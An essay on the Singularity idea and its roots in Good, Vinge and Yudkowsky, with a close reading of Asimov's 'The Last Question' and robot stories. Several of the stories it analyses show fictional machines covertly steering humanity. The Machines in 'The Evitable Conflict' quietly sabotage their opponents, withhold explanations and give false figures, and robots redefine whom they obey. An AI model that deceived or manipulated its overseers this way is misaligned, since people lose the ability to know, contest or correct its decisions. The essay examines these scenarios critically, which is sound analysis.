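# The Singularity in the fiction of Isaac Asimov, William Gibson and Charles Stross, and its influence on the idea

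## What "the Singularity" means, and the three writers

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is the supposed point at which machines more intelligent than people drive change faster than people can follow or foresee. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, gave the idea its name in the early 1980s. Other mathematicians had proposed parts of it in the 1950s and 1960s, and even before then science-fiction writers had told stories about machines that surpass their makers. By 2026 the leaders of AI companies were applying the word to the present.

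Isaac Asimov wrote about superhuman machines before the Singularity had a name. William Gibson published his best-known novel while Vinge was still developing the idea, and Charles Stross wrote in direct response to it. None of the three coined the term. "The Singularity" covers at least three claims, and whether these writers' stories changed what anyone expects of AI depends partly on which claim is meant.

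### Three claims under one word

Accelerating change is the claim that technology advances at an ever faster rate, whether or not machines become superhuman. Accounts of the idea usually start with Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of a fellow mathematician, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), which recalls a conversation between the two men about how technology and human life were speeding up. Ulam wrote that this acceleration appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people had known them. It is unclear from Ulam's sentence which of them chose the word, but both knew its technical sense. Near an essential singularity, a mathematical function does not approach any value, finite or infinite, so nobody can extend the function through that point from what they know on one side of it. Elsewhere in the obituary, Ulam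 likens von Neumann's way of forecasting politics to this kind of extension.

Ulam places the remark, which does not mention thinking machines, directly after von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann had argued that the accelerating industrial revolution was dangerous because technology, which had always had more territory to spread into, was running out of room on the globe.

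Steady acceleration also doesn't make any one date special. A quantity that doubles every two years is 32 times larger after ten years and about 1,000 times larger after twenty, but it is always finite, and the fiftieth doubling is the same kind of event as the first. Anyone who claims that the Singularity happens at a particular point needs a further reason to think so.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, supplied one. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote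 that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century, a forecast that Vinge (1993) quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a text Good wrote in 1959, and notes that Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers".

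Good's argument has a gap, because a machine that improves on its designers' work once may not be able to keep doing so. Suppose the first redesign gains one unit, and each later redesign gains *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is one half, the gains run 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the total never passes 2, so the machine gets better and then stalls. If *r* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who counts himself among the explosion's advocates, compares this threshold to that of a nuclear chain reaction, since each improvement must trigger on average more than one further improvement of similar size.

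If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an endless series of them fits into four years, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. There is no such singularity if every redesign takes two years, and Vinge never meant that anything would literally become infinite. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* classifies explosions by what AI has to improve. The first type needs only better software, the second also needs better chip technology, and the third also needs AI to improve chip production, where building new factories causes the longest delays.

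The prediction barrier, the claim that people cannot foresee a world run by minds greater than theirs, is Vinge's contribution. By his later account, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's earliest citation for *Singularity* is his short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. In it, he compared the coming of greater intelligences to the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", which an outsider cannot see into. His 1993 essay calls the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, catalogued by Elon University, he said he picked the word because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". He credited von Neumann with the term but not the idea, because he thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered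 the superhuman mind the essence of the Singularity.

Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version of the barrier to prediction with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But a poor player who cannot predict any of a good chess program's moves can still predict who will win. Similarly, if people know a superhuman machine's goal, they may be able to foresee the outcome without knowing how the machine will reach it.

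Each claim could be true even if the other two were false. For example, computers, batteries and vaccines could improve faster every decade while people, rather than machines, did all the designing. Forecasters could still predict the next decade from past trends, as the chip industry long did with Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Vinge thought such a world was possible and would produce a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

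Or picture a country where technology has stood still for a hundred years, until one laboratory builds a machine that redesigns itself into something far cleverer than any person. Its owners set it to proving theorems and nothing else. Good's loop has run its course, yet outside the building nothing has sped up, and everybody knows what tomorrow will bring, namely more theorems. (The example assumes that the owners can hold the machine to its task, which is a large assumption.)

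Vinge's favourite comparison, the rise of humans among the animals, illustrates only the barrier to prediction. No chimpanzee could have foreseen farming or cities, but humans did not develop them by redesigning their own brains, and for most of prehistory their stone tools changed very little from one millennium to the next.

Yudkowsky, who drew this three-way division in 2007 and called the prediction barrier the "event horizon", added that the claims support each other in their modest forms but contradict each other in their strong ones. For example, extending Moore's law past the first superhuman AI to predict the year 2099 contradicts the event horizon, because it makes a prediction, and the intelligence explosion, because faster designers would not keep to the old curve. He complained of people who mash the three claims into "Singularity paste". People were already blurring the idea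 by 1989, when *Analog* printed a story by Marc Stiegler that is recorded in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. A speaker in the story credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge" and explains it as a time when technology changes too fast to keep up with, leaving out the superhuman minds that were Vinge's whole point.

### Vinge's four routes and his dates

The essay of 1993, which Vinge wrote for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, gives four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

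- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between person and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first route is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. Vinge called the network and interface routes "intelligence amplification" and thought them very likely easier than pure AI, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. He had hoped they would also be safer, but after going through the proposals he admitted he could not say they were, partly because humans have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity* reported that by 2008 he had a fifth route,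 "Digital Gaia", in which the mass of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects forms a superhuman being. He liked to pair the routes with stories. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* matched superhuman AI with a novel by the physicist Hannes Alfvén and the awakened internet with a short story by Bruce Sterling.

Vinge based his forecast on hardware. Computing power had followed a steady curve for decades, and the first three routes depend on it, so he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also explained how he could be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the machines of 1993 might fall short of the brain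 by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because no one could automate the design work, and greater-than-human intelligence would never emerge.

In notes for a July 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) reported that friends kept asking whether the Singularity was on schedule. He answered that he still thought it was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, on the same timetable. He died in March 2024, six years before the end of the period he had predicted.

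Some AI developers now say that the Singularity has begun. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the claim in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, a lecture to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. He quoted Vinge's essay and announced that "the singularity is here". His evidence was that AI now contributes to its own development and to results at the frontier of mathematics and biology, and that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. This is good evidence of acceleration and some evidence of a loop like Good's. It is little evidence of a prediction barrier, since Clark spent much of the lecture telling economists what to expect.

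Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has been less consistent about the date. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast in July 2026, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026), which explained the word as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in December he placed humanity on the eve of it. This shift from present to future within five months suggests that he is using the word for a mood as much as for a threshold. Both men also lead companies that sell the technology, which is a reason to look at their evidence before their choice of words.

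### Five questions to put to a story

Whether a novel is about the Singularity doesn't depend on whether it has a clever robot in it. To decide, we can ask four questions drawn from the three claims and a fifth drawn from Good's remark about docility.

1. Does a machine surpass people? Good's definition asks for all intellectual work, so speed at sums does not qualify. Vinge made a further distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that runs very fast, and "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. A dog's mind at high speed, he suspected, would not arrive at a human insight in a thousand years.
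2. Does it improve itself? People may do all the improving, or the machine may design its own successor. Only the second is Good's loop.
3. Does change speed up, and how abruptly? Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman machines a takeoff, "slow" if it lasts years or decades and "hard" if it lasts days or months. An intelligence explosion need not be hard. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, according to *What are the differences between a singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks an explosion very likely and expects a slow takeoff all the same.
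4. Does the future become unreadable? It may do so for the characters while the reader sees perfectly well what is going on. Vinge held that writers themselves had begun to run into the barrier.
5. Who is in control afterwards? Good hoped for a docile machine. Vinge replied that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, and he doubted that built-in rules like Asimov's would change that.

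Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, a 1983 story expanded into a 1985 novel, illustrates these questions. Vinge cited it, and the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry treats it as a standard example. Vergil Ulam, a scientist, engineers intelligent cells and injects himself with them. The cells surpass him, keep improving, and remake the world around them in a matter of hours, by Vinge's account. People can no longer understand or control events. The answer to the first question, however, is that no machine surpasses people, unless the engineered cells count as machines. Bear used the biological route to superhuman intelligence ten years before Vinge listed it.

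### Asimov, Gibson and Stross

Vinge, who popularised the Singularity, taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He published fiction from 1965 onwards, including *True Names* (1981), an early story about what people would soon call cyberspace, and *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which won the Hugo Award. He said in 2001 that almost all his science fiction had dealt with the idea. Fiction was therefore part of the idea from the start, though not the fiction of Asimov, Gibson or Stross. Nine of the thirty sources listed at the end of his 1993 essay are stories or novels, none of them by Asimov or Gibson.

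Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) came to the United States from Russia as a small child, earned a doctorate in chemistry and taught biochemistry at Boston University while writing several hundred books. His robot stories began to appear in 1940, and "Runaround" (1942) set out the Three Laws of Robotics, his ranked rules for robots: do not harm people, obey people, protect yourself. He collected the early stories in *I, Robot* (1950), then published *Foundation* in 1951 and "The Last Question", about a line of ever greater computers, in 1956. In *Robots and Empire* (1985) he added a Zeroth Law, ranked above the others, which forbids a robot to harm humanity as a whole. Asimov is a forerunner, and readers who find the Singularity in his early stories are applying a later idea to them. "The Last Question" came out two years before Ulam's obituary of von Neumann and nine years before Good's paper. Asimov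 lived to see Vinge's piece in *Omni* but died before Vinge's 1993 essay.

William Gibson was born in South Carolina in 1948 and moved to Vancouver in 1972 after some years in Toronto's counterculture, according to The Paris Review's *The Art of Fiction No. 211*. *Omni* ran his story "Johnny Mnemonic" in May 1981, by Technoccult's listing, twenty months before it printed Vinge's piece. Lightspeed's *William Gibson* says his first novel, *Neuromancer* (1984), "defined the cyberpunk subgenre". Cyberpunk is science fiction about hackers, corporations and computer networks in a run-down near future, and *Neuromancer* centres on an artificial intelligence under legal restraint. Gibson followed it with two sequels and then with books set progressively closer to the present, including *Pattern Recognition* (2003), before returning to the future in *The Peripheral* (2014) and *Agency* (2020). He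 wrote *Neuromancer* when the term "Singularity" was new, and he has never adopted it. At a festival in Chicago in 2011 he called the Singularity "the geek rapture", as recorded in ISPR's *William Gibson on real vs. virtual and singularity* (2011).

Charles Stross, born in Leeds in 1964, worked as a pharmacist and then as a programmer and computer journalist before he made his living from fiction. He took up the Singularity as an existing idea. *Singularity Sky* (2003), as the SF Encyclopedia observes, is set well after the event. *Accelerando* (2005), which he assembled from nine stories in the magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction*, follows one family through the Singularity, up to the conversion of the solar system into a Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells of computers around the sun that use nearly all its energy for computing. *Glasshouse* followed in 2006. Stross's fiction also influenced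 discussion of the idea. In 2010 Vinge referred his audience to the Stross story "Antibodies" for an "amusing -- and chilling" treatment of how hard technology is to stop. A year later Stross published his case against expecting a Singularity at all.

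## Machines that design their successors: Asimov's "The Last Question"

The loop in Good's argument, in which each round begins with a more capable designer than the last, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Whether it ends in an intelligence explosion depends on how much each round gains and how long each round lasts. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, three years before his better-known paper, Good (1962) proposed teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, and explained in a note that he meant far faster than any previous development in any science.

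A nuclear reactor shows how much the length of a generation affects the speed of growth. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few of the neutrons were released late and the reaction could not grow without them. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast for the same gain per generation. Asimov's story is at the slow extreme, since each generation of machines takes a million years or more.

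### From Multivac to the AC

Asimov published the story in *Science Fiction Quarterly* in November 1956, and it was his favourite of his own stories, according to Inventaire's *The Last Question*. In the story, people ask a computer six times how to reverse entropy, which they understand as the running-down of the universe. Entropy always increases, so the stars must eventually go out.

"The Last Question" begins in May 2061 with Multivac, a computer with miles of relays and circuits that no single person fully understands. It adjusts and corrects itself because people cannot do so quickly or well enough, but this is maintenance, and nobody mentions a successor. Multivac has just worked out how to run the whole Earth on sunlight. Two tipsy technicians bet five dollars on whether the sun could ever be young again after it dies. They ask Multivac, which prints "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL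 ANSWER".

In the second episode a family is travelling to a new planet in a ship with its own computer, a Microvac, many times more complicated than Multivac. In the father's youth the only computers were Planetary ACs (automatic computers), one to a planet, each covering a hundred square miles. They had grown steadily for a thousand years until molecular valves replaced transistors, and then even the largest would fit into half the volume of a spaceship. This is the story's one abrupt advance in hardware, and Asimov doesn't say whether people or computers invented the valves. When the children cry about the stars, their father asks the Microvac how to turn the stars back on. He tells the girls that it will take care of everything and destroys the slip with the real answer, which is the same as Multivac's.

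Some 20,000 years after Multivac, the Galactic AC serves all mankind from a little world of its own, and people consult it through two-inch cubes. It has abolished old age, so the population doubles every ten years, and two officials are worrying about where to put everyone. One of them correctly reckons that people will fill a thousand galaxies in a century, but then predicts only a million in a thousand years, which is far too few. If the population kept doubling every ten years, people would pass a million galaxies in two centuries and fill all hundred billion in less than four. Asimov did put runaway growth into the story, but in population and energy use.

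Machines design machines only from the fourth episode on. By then human minds roam among the galaxies while their immortal bodies lie in suspension on the planets, and the Universal AC is a globe two feet across with most of its bulk in hyperspace. People have long had no part in making it: "Each Universal AC designed and constructed its successor." Over "a million years or more", each one gathers the data it needs to build a better machine, which then absorbs its data and individuality. This absorption deals with a difficulty that Good raised in 1962. He thought a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

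The next machine, the Cosmic AC, lies entirely in hyperspace and is made of something that is neither matter nor energy. Human minds have by now merged into a single mind called Man, which can no longer understand the machine's nature or size. The machine still takes Man's orders, and when Man tells it to collect more data on entropy, it replies that it has been doing so for a hundred billion years.

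After ten trillion years the stars are dead, and human minds fuse one by one with the last machine, now called AC. Asimov describes the fusion as "somehow not a loss but a gain". The last mind asks the question again before it fuses and gets the same answer as before. AC then has all the data there will ever be, and it spends a "timeless interval" working out every relationship within the data. It learns how to reverse entropy. Since nobody is left to tell, it answers by demonstration, beginning with "LET THERE BE LIGHT!"

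Of Asimov's loosely connected Multivac stories, "The Last Question" is the one that follows the computer's descendants. Two others are about giving a computer too much to do. In "Franchise" (1955), Multivac works out the result of a national election by questioning one voter, and in "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), it predicts crimes for the whole population and wishes it could die.

### Ten steps in "The Evitable Conflict"

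Asimov had already written about brains that help produce better brains. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), four computers called the Machines run the world's economy, and a director of research explains why nobody can check them for errors. A team of mathematicians spent several years calculating a positronic brain (the kind Asimov's robots have) that could do similar calculations. They used it to calculate a more complicated brain, used that one to calculate the next, and so on. The Machines are "the result of ten such steps".

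In Asimov's wording, "they", the mathematicians, do the designing at every step and use the brain to calculate, whereas in Good's 1965 argument the machine does the designing. Good's abstract adds that "later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". The Machines also would not meet his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. They surpass people in analysing huge amounts of data, but a character remarks that they are "not super-brains" of the kind in the Sunday supplements. Asimov says how long the first step took but not the later ones, and he does not mention an eleventh.

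Even so, after ten steps the designers no longer understand what they have made. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin says that perhaps roboticists as a whole should now die out for that reason. So people can stop understanding a technology while they are still officially its designers, well before any machine takes over the work. Good's argument omits this stage, and on this point the earlier, more modest story is more instructive than "The Last Question".

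Others had the general idea before Asimov. In *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the argument, Chalmers (2010) names as a forerunner "The Last Evolution" (1932) by John W. Campbell, who later, as an editor, published most of Asimov's early robot stories. In lectures of December 1949 that Muehlhauser quotes, von Neumann said that automata above a certain critical size could produce others more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive". Good found it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", in a passage that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. Good and Asimov's Calvin both call the thinking machine a *deus ex machina*, but the pun is too obvious to prove that Good had read the story.

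### The arithmetic of shrinking design times

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which each design cycle is shorter than the last. Either could happen without the other. He credits the argument for a speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to Yudkowsky in 1996. Its premise is that doubling the speed of computers always takes two years of a designer's own working time. Once the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on.

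This schedule fits infinitely many redesigns into four years. The running total (2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 years and so on) never reaches four, because each redesign takes only half of the remaining time. By contrast, if each Universal AC lasts exactly a million years, the total grows by a million years with each one.

A steady shortening of the design time is not always enough for a runaway. Suppose the first redesign again takes two years, the second takes half that time, the third a third of it, the fourth a quarter, and so on. Each redesign is quicker than the one before, and the time for a single redesign shrinks towards zero. But the third and fourth together take more than a year, as do the next four, the next eight, the next sixteen, and so on, so the total time grows without limit.

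| Redesigns completed | Each takes half as long as the last | Times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Each takes a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 1 million years |
| 4 | 3.75 years | 4.2 years | 4 million years |
| 10 | 3.996 years | 5.9 years | 10 million years |
| 100 | just under 4 years | 10.4 years | 100 million years |
| 1,000 | just under 4 years | 15.0 years | 1 billion years |

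Only the halving schedule produces a singularity in the mathematical sense, and no real machine could keep to it, because the thirtieth redesign would have to take about a tenth of a second. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinite version, but argues that speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human range before they reach a limit.

The middle schedule could count as an explosion by Good's looser standard. The number of completed redesigns doubles roughly every seventeen months, so if each one adds the same amount of ability, ability grows exponentially. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that most advocates have in mind faster, hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a fixed date. In the model he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and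 approaches infinity at 18 months.

Even on a million-year schedule, with no explosion, machines that design their successors can end in something like a god, if the universe lasts long enough and the gains don't run out. Asimov gives no figure for the gain per machine, so suppose that each Universal AC is 10 per cent better than the last. A thousandfold improvement then takes about 73 generations, or 73 million years, and nobody alive at any point would notice a change. But there is time for ten million such generations before the stars go out, and by then the improvement factor has more than 400,000 digits.

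### Would the generations get shorter?

In Asimov's story the generations seem to get longer. If the Cosmic AC is speaking only for itself when it mentions a hundred billion years of work, that one machine has lasted 100,000 times as long as the minimum Asimov gives for a Universal AC. Generations are slow in the story because each machine must gather data before it can build the next. The speed explosion assumes that design is nearly all thought, so it stalls wherever the designer has to wait for something that faster thinking can't hurry, such as the aging of a star. An editor's note printed with Good's 1962 paper made a similar objection, that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time.

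Thorstad adds that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up Moore's law only by using far more labour and money. Thorstad also warns against assuming that growth will stay fast because it has been fast so far. World population had been growing faster and faster when a well-known model predicted in 1960 that it would become infinite by 2026.

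On the other side, Yudkowsky argues that human history is a poor guide, because people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, as a machine could. Thorstad's chip figures are also less damaging than they look, since they show that enough extra researchers can make up for harder problems, and Solomonoff had already pointed out that artificial researchers might multiply rapidly. This is good reason to think the loop could run faster than human research, but weaker reason to expect the halving schedule, which requires the designer's speed to keep up with the difficulty of each step in every generation. Asimov's generations are absurdly long for engineering, but he was right that a working loop doesn't have to speed up.

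### A Singularity story by later adoption

"The Last Question" has superhuman machines and takes Good's loop further than Good did. It has no takeoff, hard or slow, because computers don't go from human level to far superhuman within years or decades, and people have twenty thousand years to get used to the Galactic AC. The prediction barrier is only partly present, since Man cannot understand what the Cosmic AC is but knows it will keep working on the question. Vinge doubted that such a machine would remain anyone's tool, but Asimov's computers remain tools even after no one is left to give them orders.

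Fredric Brown's "Answer", a story of a few hundred words from 1954, is nearly the opposite of Asimov's. Engineers connect the computers of ninety-six billion planets and ask the combined machine whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies, and kills the man who lunges for the switch. Hipple (2020), in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, reads this as an early treatment of Vinge's Singularity, and it does have the sudden break and the loss of control. But people build the whole machine, and it designs nothing. Neither writer combined machines that design their successors with a sudden break, which is what people now usually mean by an intelligence explosion.

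Asimov's 1956 story "The Last Question" acquired the Singularity label in 2012, when James Patrick Kelly and John Kessel included it in *Digital Rapture*, a Singularity anthology they edited for Tachyon Publications. It is the first piece of fiction in the book, which also reprints Vinge's 1993 essay. Their choice is reasonable for a book that traces where the idea came from, but it isn't evidence of what Asimov had in mind. According to the contents list in FantLab's entry for the book, the editors put the story in a part called "The End of the Human Era", although the human era in the story outlasts the stars.

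## Rules built into machines, and rule by machines: Asimov's robot stories

Good's intelligence explosion ends well only if the first ultraintelligent machine is docile, and he left open how anyone would make it so. By then Asimov had been writing about obedient robots for a quarter of a century. Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes him on why he started. He was tired of the stock plot in which a robot destroys its maker, and he wanted robots that engineers had designed, like any other machine. With Campbell, his editor, he devised three rules for them:

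1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

In the stories, engineers build these Laws so deeply into every robot's brain that the robot is physically unable to break them. In most of the plots, robots obey the Laws and still do something nobody wanted.

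### How the Laws work in "Runaround"

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that protects their station from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool. Hours later the men find the robot circling the pool, staggering as if drunk and quoting Gilbert and Sullivan.

Powell works out why. Each Law sets up a pressure in the robot's brain (Asimov calls it a potential), and the robot follows whichever is strongest. Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so the manufacturer gave the model an unusually strong Third Law. Donovan gave his order casually, so the pressure from the Second Law is weak. Near the pool, volcanic carbon monoxide eats into Speedy's iron, and the danger grows as Speedy gets closer. At a certain distance the two pressures are equal, and Speedy can neither go in nor leave.

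Asimov gives no figures, but invented ones can show how this works. Suppose the urge to turn back has a strength of 10 at the pool and falls by 1 for every ten metres away from it. An order of strength 4 then gets the robot no closer than 60 metres, while an order of strength 11 takes it all the way to the pool. The order of strength 4 would also be enough to send in a cheap robot whose urge to turn back never rises above 3.

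The men have two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat. Speedy retreats but returns to its old circle as the gas drifts away. Powell then walks out into the sun, too far to get back alone, and calls for help. The First Law outweighs the other two, and Speedy carries him into the shade. The men then send the robot to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and it returns in 42 minutes.

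As worded, the Laws are a strict ranking in which even a trivial order overrides self-preservation. A robot that followed this ranking would have walked into the gas to complete a casual errand instead of circling. The robot was expensive, which is presumably why its maker preferred to treat the Laws as pressures that trade off against each other. The drawback is that nobody can predict what a robot will do from the wording of the Laws alone, because its behavior also depends on the strength of each pressure.

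Clarke likens Speedy to Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good meals. He suggests that a deadlocked robot should either choose arbitrarily or move a short distance and think again. Choosing arbitrarily would free Speedy, but moving a short distance would not, because the pressures push it back to the circle from both sides, as the men found with the acid.

### The small errors in "The Evitable Conflict"

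"The Evitable Conflict" is set in 2052, when four Machines direct the world's production, one for each region of the Earth. War, famine and unemployment are over. Nobody has to follow the Machines' instructions, but nearly everyone does because the instructions work. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small things going wrong. World Steel has made 20,000 tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden are behind, and a food plant at Tientsin has laid off workers. An official in Shanghai puts the year's waste at just under a tenth of one per cent of turnover, up from about a thousandth of one per cent in the Machines' first years. He blames the growth of the region's yeast industry, which is twenty times its former size.

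An essay on AI in Deseret News (2026) opens with this plot and describes the Machines as "starting to glitch". Byerley fears the same, but his experts rule it out. They tell him that the circuits correct themselves and that a Machine rejects false data that clashes with the rest, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. So he suspects that people are ignoring correct answers, in particular members of the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who want to be rid of the Machines. One member, Rama Vrasayana, lost his iodine plant to a more efficient competitor. Another, Francisco Villafranca, was the engineer in charge of the canal when part of it caved in. Five directors of World Steel and at least one man at the company that ran the Almaden mines also belong. Byerley decides that the Society's members are sabotaging the economy to discredit the Machines,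 and plans to outlaw it.

Susan Calvin tells him it won't work, because nobody can disobey a Machine for long. Each departure from its instructions becomes data for its next answer. If a steel manager always makes 10 per cent more than he is told to, a Machine that needs 1,100 tons asks him for 1,000. She concludes that the Machines' errors must be deliberate. The Machines work for everyone rather than for any one person, so she thinks the First Law has become, for them, "No Machine may harm humanity". Losing the Machines would harm humanity more than anything else, so they are quietly moving their enemies out of positions of power, while hurting each of them as little as possible. Vrasayana, for example, gets a lesser job at the plant that replaced his.

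Calvin admits that this is a guess. Byerley had fed one Machine the facts about the steel and asked what had gone wrong, and it had replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." She takes this to mean that an explanation exists but that knowing it would make people unhappier. The pattern of victims fits Byerley's theory as well as hers, since both predict that members of the Society will do badly. The theories differ on whether the members followed the Machines' advice. The story's best evidence for Calvin's theory is Villafranca's account, which she never cites. He swore that he had followed the advice, and that the Machine gave a different answer when his superiors ran his figures again. The official who tells Byerley this laughs it off as an excuse. If Villafranca was telling the truth, a Machine gave him false figures and let him dig until the cut collapsed, though nobody died as far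 as the official remembers.

### Humanity, and who belongs to it

Asimov returned to Calvin's rewritten First Law 35 years later, in *Robots and Empire*, and gave it a number. In the novel, two robots, Daneel and Giskard, foresee a catastrophe for Earth, but the First Law limits what they can do to stop it because it protects each person even when everyone's survival is at stake. Daneel concludes that there must be a higher law, which forbids a robot to harm humanity as a whole or to let it be harmed by doing nothing. The other Laws then apply only where they do not conflict with this Zeroth Law.

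A human roboticist in the novel objects that humanity is an abstraction, and asks whether anyone can point to injured humanity as they can to an injured person. In a passage Clarke quotes, the robots answer that one can point to humanity, because a telepathic robot can detect the hum of all human minds together. Clarke suspects sophistry, and the reply does miss the point, since a robot that can hear the hum still doesn't know which changes in it count as harm. The robots themselves also object that the First Law deals with particular people and certainties, while the Zeroth deals with vague groups and probabilities. Asimov takes this objection seriously at the end of the book, when Giskard lets a plot to make the Earth slowly radioactive go ahead because he judges that it will drive people to settle the galaxy. The strain of not knowing whether he is right destroys his brain.

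The Zeroth Law extends the rules from each person to humanity as a whole. In "…That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), two robots reach a more alarming result by asking who counts as a human being. The government bars robots from Earth, and their manufacturer is close to ruin. Critics ask whether a robot must obey a child, a criminal or a fool, so the company builds robots that can judge whose orders deserve obedience. Its research director asks one of them, George Ten, how to win the public over. George Ten discusses the problem with an earlier model, George Nine, and they recommend tiny robot animals too simple to need the Laws, including a bird that eats only fruit flies. Left alone, the two robots then apply their training to each other. Each has learned to obey the human being who is fittest in mind, character and knowledge, regardless of "shape and form", and each concludes that the fittest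 human being it knows is the other robot.

Neither of the Georges has broken a Law. In his notes to the story in *The Complete Robot* (1982), Asimov says he kept strictly to the Three Laws but still calls it "clearly a Robot-as-Menace story". If people fixed the definition of a human being by hand, they would be protected from the Georges but not from whoever writes the definition. A character in *Robots and Empire* remarks that the Laws might be whatever the designers of robots define them to be.

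### The case for letting the Machines rule

In "Evidence", the story before "The Evitable Conflict" in *I, Robot*, Calvin argues that a robot would make the best possible head of government, since the Laws would leave it incapable of tyranny, corruption or prejudice. She is talking to Byerley, whom she believes to be a robot passing as a man. If she is right, the statesman who later worries that robots have taken over is one of them. Together the two stories give an argument with three premises:

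1. A machine can measure the good of humanity, and can do so better than people can.
2. People's welfare matters more than who makes the decisions.
3. The Machines do pursue that good, and make no serious mistakes about it.

The first premise is safe for some things, such as famine and war, which are bad on any measure. Calvin claims much more when she says that perhaps a pastoral world with fewer people would be best, or a caste society, and that only the Machines know which. The story's Earth has 3.3 billion inhabitants. Suppose that each has a welfare of 6 on some scale, and that a pastoral Earth would hold 1 billion people with a welfare of 9. The crowded world has the larger total, 19.8 billion against 9 billion, but the pastoral world has the higher average. Data can't show whether the total or the average is the right measure, so a Machine that settles the question is choosing an ethical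 theory for everyone. One of Byerley's officials says that the Machines cannot even grade cotton, because expert buyers do it by feel and can't say what they are feeling for. Most people would find it at least as hard to say what makes a life go well.

The Society for Humanity challenges the second premise by complaining that the Machines are destroying human initiative. Calvin replies that humanity never had a say in its future and was always at the mercy of the climate, the economy and the fortunes of war. But the weather never harmed people for opposing it, as the Machines do. People could also study those forces and argue about what to do, which they can't do with a policy the Machines conceal. People can leave a decision to someone else and still run their own lives, as a patient does with a surgeon, but only if they know the decision is being made.

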